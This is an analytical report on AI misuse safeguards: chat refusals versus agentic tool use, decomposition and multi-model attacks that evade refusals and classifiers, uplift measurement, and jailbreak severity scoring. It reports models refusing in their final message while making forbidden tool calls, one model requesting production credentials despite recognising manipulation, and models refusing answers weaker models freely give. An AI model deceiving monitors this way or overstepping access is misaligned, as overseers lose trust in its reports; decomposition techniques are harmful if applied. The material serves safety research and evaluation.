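Identity checks protect a model only if the verified person is the one using it. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few members of a private online forum had gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor. A source said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems.

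The incident happened before the current tiers existed and caused no known harm, but it shows that untrusted people can still get access to a model restricted to trusted organisations. Physical security keys make it much harder to steal an account remotely, but they do less to stop a member who willingly shares access or misuses it. Background checks and limits on the number of users reduce that risk without removing it.

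Verification also can't establish that a particular job is legitimate. A qualified penetration tester may attack a system without its owner's permission. Anthropic asks in-house and government testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but this is only a promise about what they will do. A verified user may also lose control of the model. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misaligned behaviour as well as misuse, and advises customers to isolate the models and review their actions.

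The companies therefore still need to monitor verified users. Verification makes this easier. A monitor needs reliable identity or a similar signal to connect requests made in different places, and a company that knows who holds an account can investigate and withdraw access. This protection is weaker against an insider whose requests look like the work Anthropic or OpenAI approved.

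## Does a refusal in chat predict what a model does in a longer task?

If a model that refuses a direct request also refused the same work in every other form, companies would depend less on vetting and monitoring. Developers often test refusals with single requests. Fable 5 passed such a test shortly before Amazon's researchers got around one of its refusals.

Research from 2026 suggests that a refusal in chat is weak evidence about what a model will do when it has tools or receives the work in parts. Models tend to act less often on requests they have refused in chat, but models with nearly the same refusal rate in chat can behave very differently with tools. Capable models that refuse about nine in ten harmful tasks also complete many of the same tasks when someone divides them up.

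### The same request with and without tools

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared what five openly available models said in chat with what they did when they had tools. The researchers wrote 384 harmful requests set in finance, health care, education and law, each in three versions. The first was an ordinary chat message, the second added tools for things like changing a student's grade or starting a wire transfer, and the third kept the tools but used a more insistent or manipulative prompt.

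To score actions, the researchers wrote 20 fixed rules that check each tool call for problems such as a request for protected data or a missing authorization. They then calculated *conditioned divergence*, the share of requests refused in chat for which the model made an unsafe call in the version with tools. Qwen3-14B, for instance, refused about 289 of the 384 requests in chat and made unsafe calls on about 150 of those 289, or 52%.

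The table gives the results without added pressure. The last column follows from the rates that Gupta and colleagues published.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe calls on requests it had refused | Unsafe calls on requests it had not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

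A refusal in chat has some predictive value, since every model made unsafe calls less often on requests it had refused. Llama's rate of unsafe calls was half as high on those requests, but Qwen's was only slightly lower. Refusal rates are still a poor way to compare models. Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen made unsafe calls on more than twice as large a share of the requests it had refused.

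Command R's figure is low partly because it seldom uses tools. It called a tool on 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also used tools on 40% of benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama. A model that rarely calls tools will look safe on this measure even if it has poor judgement about when to call them.

Replacing the operator's neutral instructions with a safety reminder reduced divergence from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 37% to 11% for Llama, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen. Adding pressure to the request raised divergence for Qwen and Mistral and made little difference for the other models, so most of the divergence did not depend on jailbreak-style prompting.

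The scoring looks reliable. The rules flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of benign runs. Claude Opus 5 identified the refusals in chat, and Claude Fable 5 agreed with it on 97.4% of a sample, although two models from one company may share some errors. A more serious weakness is that only the prompts for the tool versions named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the setting.

In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight openly available models the same harmful requests in chat and in tool use, varying only the instructions and tools around each request. Moving from chat to tool use lowered every model's refusal rate. The drop ranged from 15.5 percentage points for Gemma-4-12B to 84.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B, which refused 94% of requests in chat and 10% in tool use.

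The researchers also tested conditions between ordinary chat and full tool use. Telling a model that it was an autonomous assistant, without giving it tools, had little consistent effect. Showing it the tools but asking for an answer in prose produced between 23% and 62% of the full drop in refusals, even after the researchers removed an instruction to use tools. The mere presence of tools therefore caused a large part of the change. The comparison between chat and tool use is imperfect because a judge model identified refusals in chat, while software checked for the relevant tool calls. However, this difference in scoring is unlikely to explain a drop of 84 points.

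### The refusal direction

Gupta and colleagues looked inside the models for the cause. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers over harmful prompts, averaged them again over benign prompts, and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to a length of 1, is the *refusal direction*:

r = (average for harmful prompts − average for benign prompts) / length of the difference

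For any new prompt, the researchers could then calculate how far the model's internal state, x, lies along this direction:

refusal activation = x · r

The method comes from a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues, who reported that a single direction largely controls refusal in chat models. Removing it suppressed refusals, and adding it made models refuse harmless requests.

In four of the five models, all but Llama, refusal activation was lower when the model had tools than when it received the matching request in chat. In all five, lower activation predicted unsafe calls. When a run with an unsafe call and a run without one are picked at random, the unsafe run has the lower activation 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance.

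A signal can predict behaviour without causing it, so the researchers tested for causation by resetting the activation in runs with tools to its value for the matching chat prompt. If the weakened signal were the only cause of the unsafe tool calls, most of them should have disappeared.

| Model | Unsafe calls that disappeared | Unsafe share of the calls that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13% | 96% |
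| Mistral-7B | 20% | 93% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 89% |
| Command R 7B | 34% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 90% | 80% |

Only Gemma improved greatly, and it had made few unsafe calls to begin with. Llama's small improvement is unsurprising, because its activation had hardly fallen, leaving little to restore. In every model, most of the drop in unsafe calls came from the model making no call at all, and nearly all the remaining calls were unsafe. The direction therefore seems to affect whether a model acts much more than how safely it acts.

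Strengthening the signal beyond its normal level had the same problem. In Mistral and Llama, strengthening it enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of benign ones. A smaller increase worked better in Mistral, cutting unsafe calls from 27% to 17% of harmful requests with no loss of benign tool use. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the direction is more useful for detecting risk than for controlling it.

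The name "refusal direction" is also an overstatement. Removing the direction from models in chat reduced refusals in Command R, Mistral and Llama but increased them in Qwen and Gemma. Refusal may depend on several directions, or on layers and positions in the text that the intervention did not reach.

Rodríguez and colleagues offer a more specific account by separating whether a model recognizes harm from whether it refuses. They found that a model's internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from benign ones fairly well when tools were present. But at the same level of harm, as represented in that activity, models with tools were less likely to refuse, so the harm had to be more pronounced before they did.

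The difference was greatest for the third of harmful requests with the weakest internal signal of harm. Refusal rates for these were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than in chat. This may matter for dual-use work, where a single step often looks only mildly suspicious. But each request tested was harmful as a whole, so applying the result to code review or repair is an extrapolation.

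Neither group could establish which part of training creates the gap. Both ran their main tests with extended reasoning switched off where possible, and a model that reasons before acting might behave differently.

### Refusing and acting in the same interaction

A model that refuses a task in one conversation and does the task in another may have made two different decisions. It is harder to explain why a model would decline in words and carry out the forbidden action in the same interaction.

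Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, count contradictions in which a model makes a forbidden tool call but refuses in its final message. They tested six leading models from early 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on tasks in six regulated fields. Most of the tasks used known jailbreak techniques. An interaction counted only if the final message also contained none of the personal data that the researchers had planted.

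Even when the operator's instructions told the models to check that each action was authorized, about 5% of the interactions (219) contained a contradiction, in which the model refused in words but made a forbidden call. All six models did this at least once. The share is much larger among only the interactions in which the model refused in words. Under instructions that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 interactions and made a forbidden call in 211 of them, or 79%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figure was 7%. Anyone who monitored only GPT-5.2's messages would have mistaken those 211 interactions for safe ones.

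Some contradictions are less troubling than they sound. Tool calls come before the final message, so a model might open a record, see what it contains and then decline to pass it on. The test can't distinguish this from a model that acts while claiming not to. Cartagena and Teixeira argue that the call is itself the violation, because in a real system the query would already have run. Their argument is convincing for a payment or a deletion but less so for reading a file. Their tools were also mock-ups that returned all the data they held, and in four of the six fields any call to a data tool counted as forbidden.

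Leaks of personal data were a bigger danger than contradictions. Under the safety instructions, the models made a forbidden call and then revealed personal data in 1% to 33% of interactions, depending on the model, while contradictions occurred in 1% to 7%. A model that never refuses would have no contradictions, so a low rate of contradictions is reassuring only if forbidden calls are also rare.

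Claude Sonnet 4.5 had by far the best record on forbidden calls, largely because it avoided tools. Under neutral instructions, it made no calls in 74% of interactions. In interactions with at least one call, each of the six models stayed within the rules only 11% to 24% of the time. Command R showed the same pattern.

Claude's reasoning in one case suggests how a model can recognise a problem and act anyway. Claude identified the prompt as an attempt at manipulation and resolved not to help bypass security. It then requested four sets of production credentials, reasoning that the tools had their own access controls. In that run, they did, and the controls blocked the requests. Across the experiment, blocking forbidden calls kept a good deal of data out of the models' answers but did not measurably reduce how often the models attempted them.

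*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models in five languages for the same contradiction. The requests were plainly wrong but phrased as ordinary office work, such as setting a recruitment filter to show only men. The tools were generic, so a model could not recognise a bad request from a tool's name. In 8.57% of the sessions with a substantive tool call, the model took a harmful action and also refused or objected on ethical grounds.

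Few sessions included a substantive call, so these contradictions made up only about 0.7% of all trials. They were also concentrated in certain models. Llama 4 Scout contradicted itself in half of its sessions with a substantive call, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made no substantive calls. All six models in *Mind the GAP* made forbidden calls, so these three may have done better because they are better models, because the requests were more obviously wrong, or because the trials didn't use jailbreak techniques.

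The exact frequency of contradictions is uncertain because a judge model identified them. One of the researchers labelled 83 Portuguese cases without knowing which model had produced them, and agreed with only two-thirds of the contradictions the judge had found. Correcting for the judge's errors gives an estimate of 12.9%, with a range of 4.9% to 24.1%. The judge was better at recognising harmful actions, and its labels matched the researcher's in 89% of cases.

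Bonás and colleagues also replayed the stored calls in a simulated company. In 69% of the contradictory cases, the calls changed something, such as a file or a candidate's status, even though the model had objected.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) studied seven small open models that could call a tool to fetch a web page. When the models called the tool for a harmful request, they also wrote a refusal 33.6% of the time. Fetching a page does little harm by itself, so the researchers also judged the answers that followed the calls. On average, 74.5% of those answers were harmful.

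They also found the opposite mismatch. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of harmful requests, so it would look the safest of the seven models to anyone who counted only calls. But it often answered from its own knowledge instead, and 67.2% of its responses were harmful overall. An evaluation therefore has to examine both the model's actions and its text.

The percentages from these works can't be compared directly, because they describe different events and divide by different totals.

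| Work | What counts | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Unsafe call with tools on a request refused in a separate chat | Requests refused in chat | 10% to 52%, by model |
| Rodríguez and colleagues | Fall in the refusal rate between chat and tool use | Harmful requests | 15.5 to 84.4 points, by model |
| Cartagena and Teixeira | Refusal and forbidden call in one interaction | All interactions under safety instructions | About 5% |
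| Bonás and colleagues | Refusal or ethical objection and harmful action in one session | Sessions with a substantive call | 8.57% |
| Nawal and colleagues | Written refusal alongside a call | Calls made for harmful requests | 33.6% |

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that the contradictions arise because safety training mostly rewards what a model writes, while the choice of a tool call may depend on partly separate processes. The later work on internal activity is consistent with this idea but doesn't prove it. Any separation is incomplete, because training on text can also affect tool calls. After Nawal and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, the models that still used tools for benign requests made fewer harmful calls, though they still made some.

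Nawal and colleagues also found that replacing the requested operation with a neutral one changed the rate of tool calls by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 8 points for replacing the topic. Fable similarly responded differently to "review" and "fix", but the two cases are only loosely comparable. Neutralising the operation in their test usually made the request less harmful, whereas fixing unfamiliar code still requires reviewing it.

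### Harmful tasks divided into parts

In the tests so far, the user states the harmful aim in a single request. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks that an agent can receive either whole or in parts. The tasks include stealing data, falsifying audit records and committing financial fraud in a simulated company with databases, messaging, file storage and a code-hosting service. Each task divides into three to nine parts, with an average of six.

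DecompBench erased the agent's conversation history after every part, so only changes to the company's systems, such as saved files, carried over. It therefore tests decomposition, not staged requests within one conversation.

The researchers showed each part to three safety classifiers, without the full task or the other parts, to check that it looked harmless. The classifiers labelled between 96.5% and 97.3% of the parts benign. In a sample of 150 parts, human judgement matched the classifiers' labels for 95% to 99% of them.

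That is a good result, but about 45 of the roughly 1,500 parts still looked suspicious. If each belonged to a different task, they would affect about 18% of the tasks. The check also covers only how a part looks. A part may pass because the action is harmless or because the wording doesn't reveal the action's purpose.

The test covered seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. A divided task counted as refused if the model declined any part, and as completed only if the agent achieved every required result.

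| | Six models | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused the whole task | 88.3% to 96.4% | 23.8% |
| Refused at least one part | 5.5% to 16.6% | 1.8% |
| Completed the whole task | At most 2.8% | 15.7% |
| Completed the divided task | 42.7% to 68.3% | 32.0% |

Whether these models refused a whole task barely predicted whether they would do it in parts. The model that refused least when asked directly also completed the fewest divided tasks. Refusals were involved in 2.8% to 32.1% of the divided tasks that an agent failed to complete, depending on the model. In the other failures, the agent tried and could not do the work.

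The larger models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer divided tasks than the smaller GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. After reading records of the runs, Kothamasu and colleagues attributed this to overthinking. They ran the larger models only once, but repeated runs of the smaller ones gave similar results.

The scoring is fairly reliable, because software checked about three-quarters of the required results directly, for example by looking for a new row in a database. GPT-4o graded the rest, at least in part, and agreed with one of the researchers on 91% of a sample.

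As a control, the researchers gave the whole tasks to a small model with its safety training removed. It refused none of them but also failed to complete any, so the tasks require some ability. The control doesn't show whether a stronger model without safety training could have completed them, which would matter for judging uplift.

Legitimate users make many of the same requests, so not every accepted part is a mistake by the model. DecompBench is strong evidence that judging parts in isolation fails against someone who deliberately divides a task, but much weaker evidence about whether a model could recognise the aim if it had the full history.

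*MoCHA* (Zhou, Wahed and colleagues, 2025), an older benchmark of malicious coding requests, did keep the steps in one conversation. It divided a task into as many as five steps, which could become more openly malicious. Commercial models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rejected between 13.0% and 54.5% of the test prompts on average, and openly available models between 2.5% and 49.0%. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because newer models have replaced all of those tested and the averages combine conversations with single prompts.

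Training can help models refuse malicious requests. After Zhou and colleagues trained open models on examples from their benchmark, the models also rejected more malicious prompts from other collections, with gains of up to 32.4%. The models kept their general coding ability on ordinary coding tests, but those tests don't measure whether the models had also begun to refuse legitimate security work.

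*Refused in Chat, Written in Code* (Kumar and Maple, 2026) reports a more recent test of coding agents, which gave unsafe answers in 24 of 2,448 baseline trials and in all 816 trials of a longer workflow.

### From clear-cut harm to security work

Most of these tests use requests that nearly everyone would want a model to decline, such as falsifying an audit log. Such requests make the tests easy to score, but they are unlike much dual-use work. *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how harmful intent in cybersecurity often disappears into the technical content of a request. A model that opens a source file to look for a flaw makes the same tool call whether it is helping a maintainer or an attacker, so a fixed rule about forbidden calls could not distinguish the two cases.

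The gap between chat and action could be larger in security work than in these tests, because each step shows weaker signs of harm, and the models that Rodríguez and colleagues studied needed stronger signs to refuse when using tools than in chat. The gap could also matter less, since many of the steps are legitimate and a model should carry them out. To tell which is right, we need data on real dual-use tasks, including how often models wrongly refuse defenders.

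Existing collections of malicious coding prompts are of limited help. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviewed 13 of them and found that each was built using a different procedure. A model that refuses 90% of one collection and 60% of another may therefore be no less consistent than one that refuses 75% of each.

Agents also cause harm in long tasks when the user's request is harmless. In *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that work in a project's files, 64.6% of runs had a harmful outcome and only 2.2% had a justified refusal. In one group of tasks, the user asked for something harmless and there was no attacker, but 68.3% of runs ended in harm because the agent chose an unsafe way to do the task. A test that counts only refusals would not detect this harm, because the agent had no reason to refuse the request.

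Another limitation is that the findings about the refusal direction come from open models with at most 70 billion parameters, because researchers need access to a model's parameters to examine its internal activity. The same mechanism may or may not operate in Fable or Astra, whose safety classifiers could also stop some actions that the models don't refuse. DecompBench included strong commercial models but measured only their behaviour.

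Bonás and colleagues paired 11 of their harmful requests with legitimate tasks that needed the same operations, so that a model could not score well just by avoiding tools. Across all 30 models, 82.8% of attempts at the legitimate tasks succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every legitimate task and took no harmful action on the paired requests. This design would suit tests of dual-use work well, but the pairs would be harder to build for security work, where the legitimate and the harmful request may be identical.

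## Do harmless-looking answers add up to a capability the user lacked?

Six of the seven models in DecompBench completed between 43% and 68% of the harmful tasks when the tasks were divided into parts, but completing a task doesn't necessarily give the user a capability they lacked. The user might have managed the same task with a free model on a home computer. To judge whether the protected model added a capability, an evaluator has to know what the user could have done without it.

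### Three results to compare

To measure uplift, an evaluator compares how many tasks from the same set a user completes alone, with other tools the user could get, and with the protected model. The other tools include search engines, security scanners, and models with weak safeguards or none. Uplift is the number of tasks completed with the protected model minus the higher of the other two counts. An evaluator who leaves out the other tools will credit the protected model with help that was available elsewhere.

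The figures below are made up, but they show why a high attack success rate is not evidence of uplift by itself.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| User alone | 60% | 2% |
| User with other available tools | 93% | 5% |
| User with the protected model | 95% | 30% |
| Uplift | 2 points | 25 points |

If the safeguard was meant to withhold all these tasks, the third row is also the attack success rate. By that measure, the safeguard did far worse on the easy tasks, even though nearly all the successes on them would have happened without the protected model. Most successes on the hard tasks would not have. The subtraction resembles the leakage formula, but it counts completed tasks, whereas the formula compares a user's belief before and after consulting a model.

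Many published results have no such baseline. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. On its test of chemical misuse, the figure is 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures help compare safeguards, but they would be the same whether the attacker learned something new or only what is already in a textbook.

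FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get past four models' safeguards reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held in July, while those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be bypassed for under $300. These estimates don't measure how much any of the models would help an attacker. But a capable model that anyone can unlock for $300 should be part of the baseline when someone measures what Fable or Sol adds to the tools already available.

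### Questions that strong models refuse and weak ones get wrong

Brown and colleagues argue that most safety tests can't measure uplift, meaning what a strong model adds beyond weaker tools, because their tasks are too easy. A web search or an unguarded open model can solve most of them. When they used one simple jailbreak on the chemical, biological and cybercrime parts of HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, most models, including weak ones, scored above 80%.

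*Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses* (BSD) is a set of harder questions built from WMDP. The researchers started with 4,800 rewritten questions. Three strong models that would answer harmful questions agreed on the answers to 4,042 of them, and safety-trained Claude models refused 1,227 of those. The researchers kept only the refused questions that weak open models got wrong in at least four of five runs, which left 50 on biology and some on cybersecurity.

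The last step removed nearly all the questions that Claude had refused. Random guessing would have removed well under half, so the weak models could evidently answer many of them without guessing. In most of these cases, Claude had refused to give an answer that a much weaker, freely available model could supply.

For the 50 biology questions that remained, the researchers define uplift as a difference between two rates:

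uplift = share answered correctly using the strong model − share answered correctly by the weak model alone

The weak model was Qwen2.5-7B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer. It scored close to the 25% expected from guessing randomly among four options. The table shows the share of questions it answered correctly with each strong model's help. All of these models are old, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

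| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak tested | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% |

Compared with asking directly, decomposition raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 51 points and GPT-5's by 49. These gains overstate the uplift, because the direct scores are low due to refusals and an attacker who is refused can still guess. Measured against the weak model, the uplift was about 41 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 25 for GPT-5 and 20 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It was largest for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, at about 57 points each, although most of o3-mini's uplift was available by asking it directly.

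Refusals still limited the attack. GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the pieces and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42.0%, even though the pieces were supposed to look harmless. Brown and colleagues also found that dividing ordinary WMDP questions, which models answer without refusing, lowered accuracy. The gain on the harder questions therefore seems to come from knowledge that the strong model would otherwise have withheld, rather than from the division itself.

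The size of the gain is less certain. The published margins of two or three points seem to reflect only variation between runs, and with just 50 questions, a different selection could move a score by about seven points. The filter favoured questions that weak models got wrong, so ruling out a weak model's answer and guessing among the rest would score about a third, well below GPT-5's 50.6%. The gains were measured on multiple-choice biology questions, so they are weak evidence about finding or exploiting software flaws.

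A more serious problem is that BSD lacks a third comparison, with strong open models. A question entered the benchmark only if GPT-4.1 and two openly available models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, gave the same answer. Since that answer counted as correct, both open models would score close to 100%, almost by construction. An attacker who could use either of them didn't need GPT-5 or Claude. BSD shows uplift over a small model working alone, but it can't show uplift over the best tools available at the time. Its result is most relevant when the protected models are ahead of every open one.

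### How well the detectors did

Brown and colleagues also tested whether a safety classifier could recognise the pieces of a refused question. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | Jailbreak prompts | Pieces of questions | Pieces, with the user's history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B), as released | 0.71 | 0.60 | Not given |
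| Llama Guard 3 (8B), trained on these attacks | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | Not given | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The released classifier was barely better than chance on the pieces. Training helped, but the training examples came from the same attacks as the test, an advantage a defender wouldn't usually have.

For the last column, the detector judged a user instead of a single request. It received up to 30 of the user's most suspicious requests, out of as many as 400. The history helped the larger model a lot but barely helped the small classifier, which suggests that a detector has to be fairly capable to use it. False alarms rose sharply when only a small share of a user's requests were harmful.

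These detectors date from the same period as the models they protected. The harmless requests in the test were also pieces of ordinary WMDP questions, so they covered the same hazardous subjects as the harmful ones. Most customers' requests would be easier to distinguish from misuse, but a security researcher's might not be.

### Combinations of models

In BSD, the weak model is the baseline, but it also does part of the attacker's work. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) studied this division of labour directly in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, pairing a capable model that refuses malicious requests with a weaker one that accepts them. Together, the models produced vulnerable code, hacking scripts, manipulative tweets and explicit images at much higher rates than either did alone.

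The 2025 conference version of *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* adds that the combination sometimes did ten times as well, without any malicious output from the capable model. A tenfold rise could be from 1% to 10% or from 9% to 90%, so the ratio alone doesn't show how dangerous the combination was. The experiments also began with models from 2024 or earlier, so their rates are no guide to current products.

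The finding that testing models separately can miss dangerous combinations has held up better. Even if a developer correctly concludes that one model refuses every malicious request and that a weaker model can't do much harm, the two can be dangerous together. The developer also can't test every pairing, because new open models appear all the time.

*Divide, Consult, Conquer* (Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models. With help from GPT-5.5, one locally run model completed 8 of 14 security tasks that it had failed alone, but a smaller one completed only 2 of 21. However, GPT-5.5's refusals of the full tasks were partly due to a prompt that the researchers had added.

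If gains depend this much on the user's own model, a developer can't express a protected model's uplift as a single figure. Better open models may reduce uplift by raising the baseline, but they could also increase it by being more capable in combination with a protected model.

### A trial with people

A small model is a convenient substitute for an attacker, but people know different things and use help differently. The research organisation RAND ran a randomised trial for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) to measure how access to AI affects what less skilled attackers can do. In the trial, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 157 participants attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026.

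The trial found no statistically significant uplift. Participants generally struggled even with AI, and they almost never succeeded at the harder challenges. A trial of 157 people could miss a modest gain, but the result suggests that a model's knowledge was not enough for a novice who couldn't apply it.

That conclusion may already be out of date. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that compared AI agents with humans, concluded that the AI of April 2026 makes offensive capabilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 did, even to people without special expertise. When an agent carries out the work itself, the user has much less need to know how to apply advice. But the follow-up is weaker evidence of uplift in the strict sense, because it didn't compare people who had the agent with people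 who didn't.

### A baseline that moves

Uplift also changes as other tools improve, even if the protected model stays the same. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, says of defence that capabilities considered advanced today may become commonplace.

AISI has estimated how fast the baseline moves in software security. The strongest open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, performed about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer exercises in simulated networks, it matched Opus 4.5, released seven months before GLM-5.2. The comparable gap for open models released between January and September 2025 was six to ten months. The Decoder reported that the short test covers 70 tasks at four difficulty levels, including vulnerability research and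 web exploitation.

If the gap stays at four to seven months, a refusal that withholds a real capability today will withhold much less by next summer. The delay can still be valuable because it gives defenders time to find and fix flaws. The estimate also suggests that uplift lasts longer for long pieces of work than for short ones. Open models may soon be able to answer a single question about a known kind of flaw, but they may take longer to match an agent that can carry out a whole attack.

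### Anthropic's severity scale

A developer that learns of a bypass has to judge its severity quickly, and others may disagree with its judgment. Two weeks after the US government restricted Fable 5, the think tank CNAS (2026) wrote that the exact severity of the bypass was still contested. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale meant to give companies and governments a common language for such cases. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was working on the scale with Microsoft, Google, other partners and Amazon, which has itself made findings of the kind the scale would be used to judge.

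The *Cyber Jailbreak Severity* (CJS) scale has four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Lowest and highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Zero for no gain; 4 for expert-level output, or a large acceleration of experts' work, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | Zero if it works on only one vulnerability; higher the more widely it works |
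| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Higher the more of the work the model does |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Zero if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret; full marks if it is public |

Capability gain measures uplift, and a score of zero on it makes the result CJS-0, or "Informational". Otherwise, the scorer adds the scores on the four axes and converts the total to a level. The levels above CJS-0 are Low (1), Medium (2), High (3) and Critical (4), and Anthropic intends each to be several times more serious than the one below.

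A scorer may raise the calculated level if the formula seems to underestimate the real risk, but may not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise a level: an output that is alarming by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software; a weakness that will take a long time to fix; and a technique that becomes materially worse when combined with other known techniques.

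Parts of the scale work well for tasks done in stages. The capability gain score is lower if the user needs expert judgement to pick the useful outputs from the useless ones, because the user is then supplying the skill that the model was supposed to replace. The breadth score is higher for a technique that works on many tasks, partly because such a technique is more likely to cover every step of an attack. But the scale applies only to jailbreaks, and there may be no jailbreak if a user builds something dangerous entirely from answers the developer meant to allow.

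Because the axes are added together, a public, easy technique that gives attackers slightly more than they had could get the same total as a secret one that produces expert-level attacks. Scores can be raised but not lowered, so there is a way to correct the secret technique's rating but no way to fix the public one's if it is too high.

### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a free logging component used by very many programs. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let attackers run their own code on affected machines.

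Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell at different points in time. It assumes that no other tool or model could find the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak is severe at that point. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain and the overall score are both zero. The model's behavior and accuracy are the same in both cases, but the score falls because an attacker can now get the same thing elsewhere.

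A score of zero for finding a famous flaw such as Log4Shell is reasonable for the output, but it may understate the danger of the technique that produced it. In 2021, a model would have had to work the flaw out from the code. A current model's training data probably includes many descriptions of Log4Shell, so it could recognise the flaw without being able to find a new one of the same kind. If it can also find new ones, the technique is dangerous despite the zero. A test on a famous flaw can't distinguish these two cases, so a scorer would also need results on unfamiliar code.

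A CJS score depends on when someone calculates it, so it is hard to interpret without a date and a list of the tools the scorer used for comparison. By contrast, the base score in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10, describes the flaw itself. Log4Shell still has a base score of 10, even though scanners can now detect it.

### Criticism and a later proposal

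Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* discusses lessons from CVSS and two other systems: EPSS, which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, and SSVC, which helps an organisation decide what to do about it. A severity score alone is not enough to do either. CJS has the same limitation, since a developer that knows a jailbreak is "Medium" still has to decide whether blocking it is worth the additional false blocks.

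Another problem is that Anthropic's draft doesn't provide for an independent scorer. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Gleave, describes developers that listen to outside researchers but contest the severity of their findings, set their own timetables for updating safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. A common scale would make such disagreements more specific, but it wouldn't settle them if the developer also chose the final score.

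In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system, modelled on CVSS. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's axes, which suggests that the industry is converging on a definition of severity that includes uplift.

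### An unofficial score for the Fable 5 bypass

The public facts about Amazon's report are enough for a rough CJS score. This estimate is unofficial, and neither Anthropic nor the US government has endorsed it.

Capability gain is the first criterion and probably determines the bypass's rating. In Anthropic's retests, weaker models found the same flaws and produced the same demonstration. On that evidence, the bypass added no capability and rates CJS-0.

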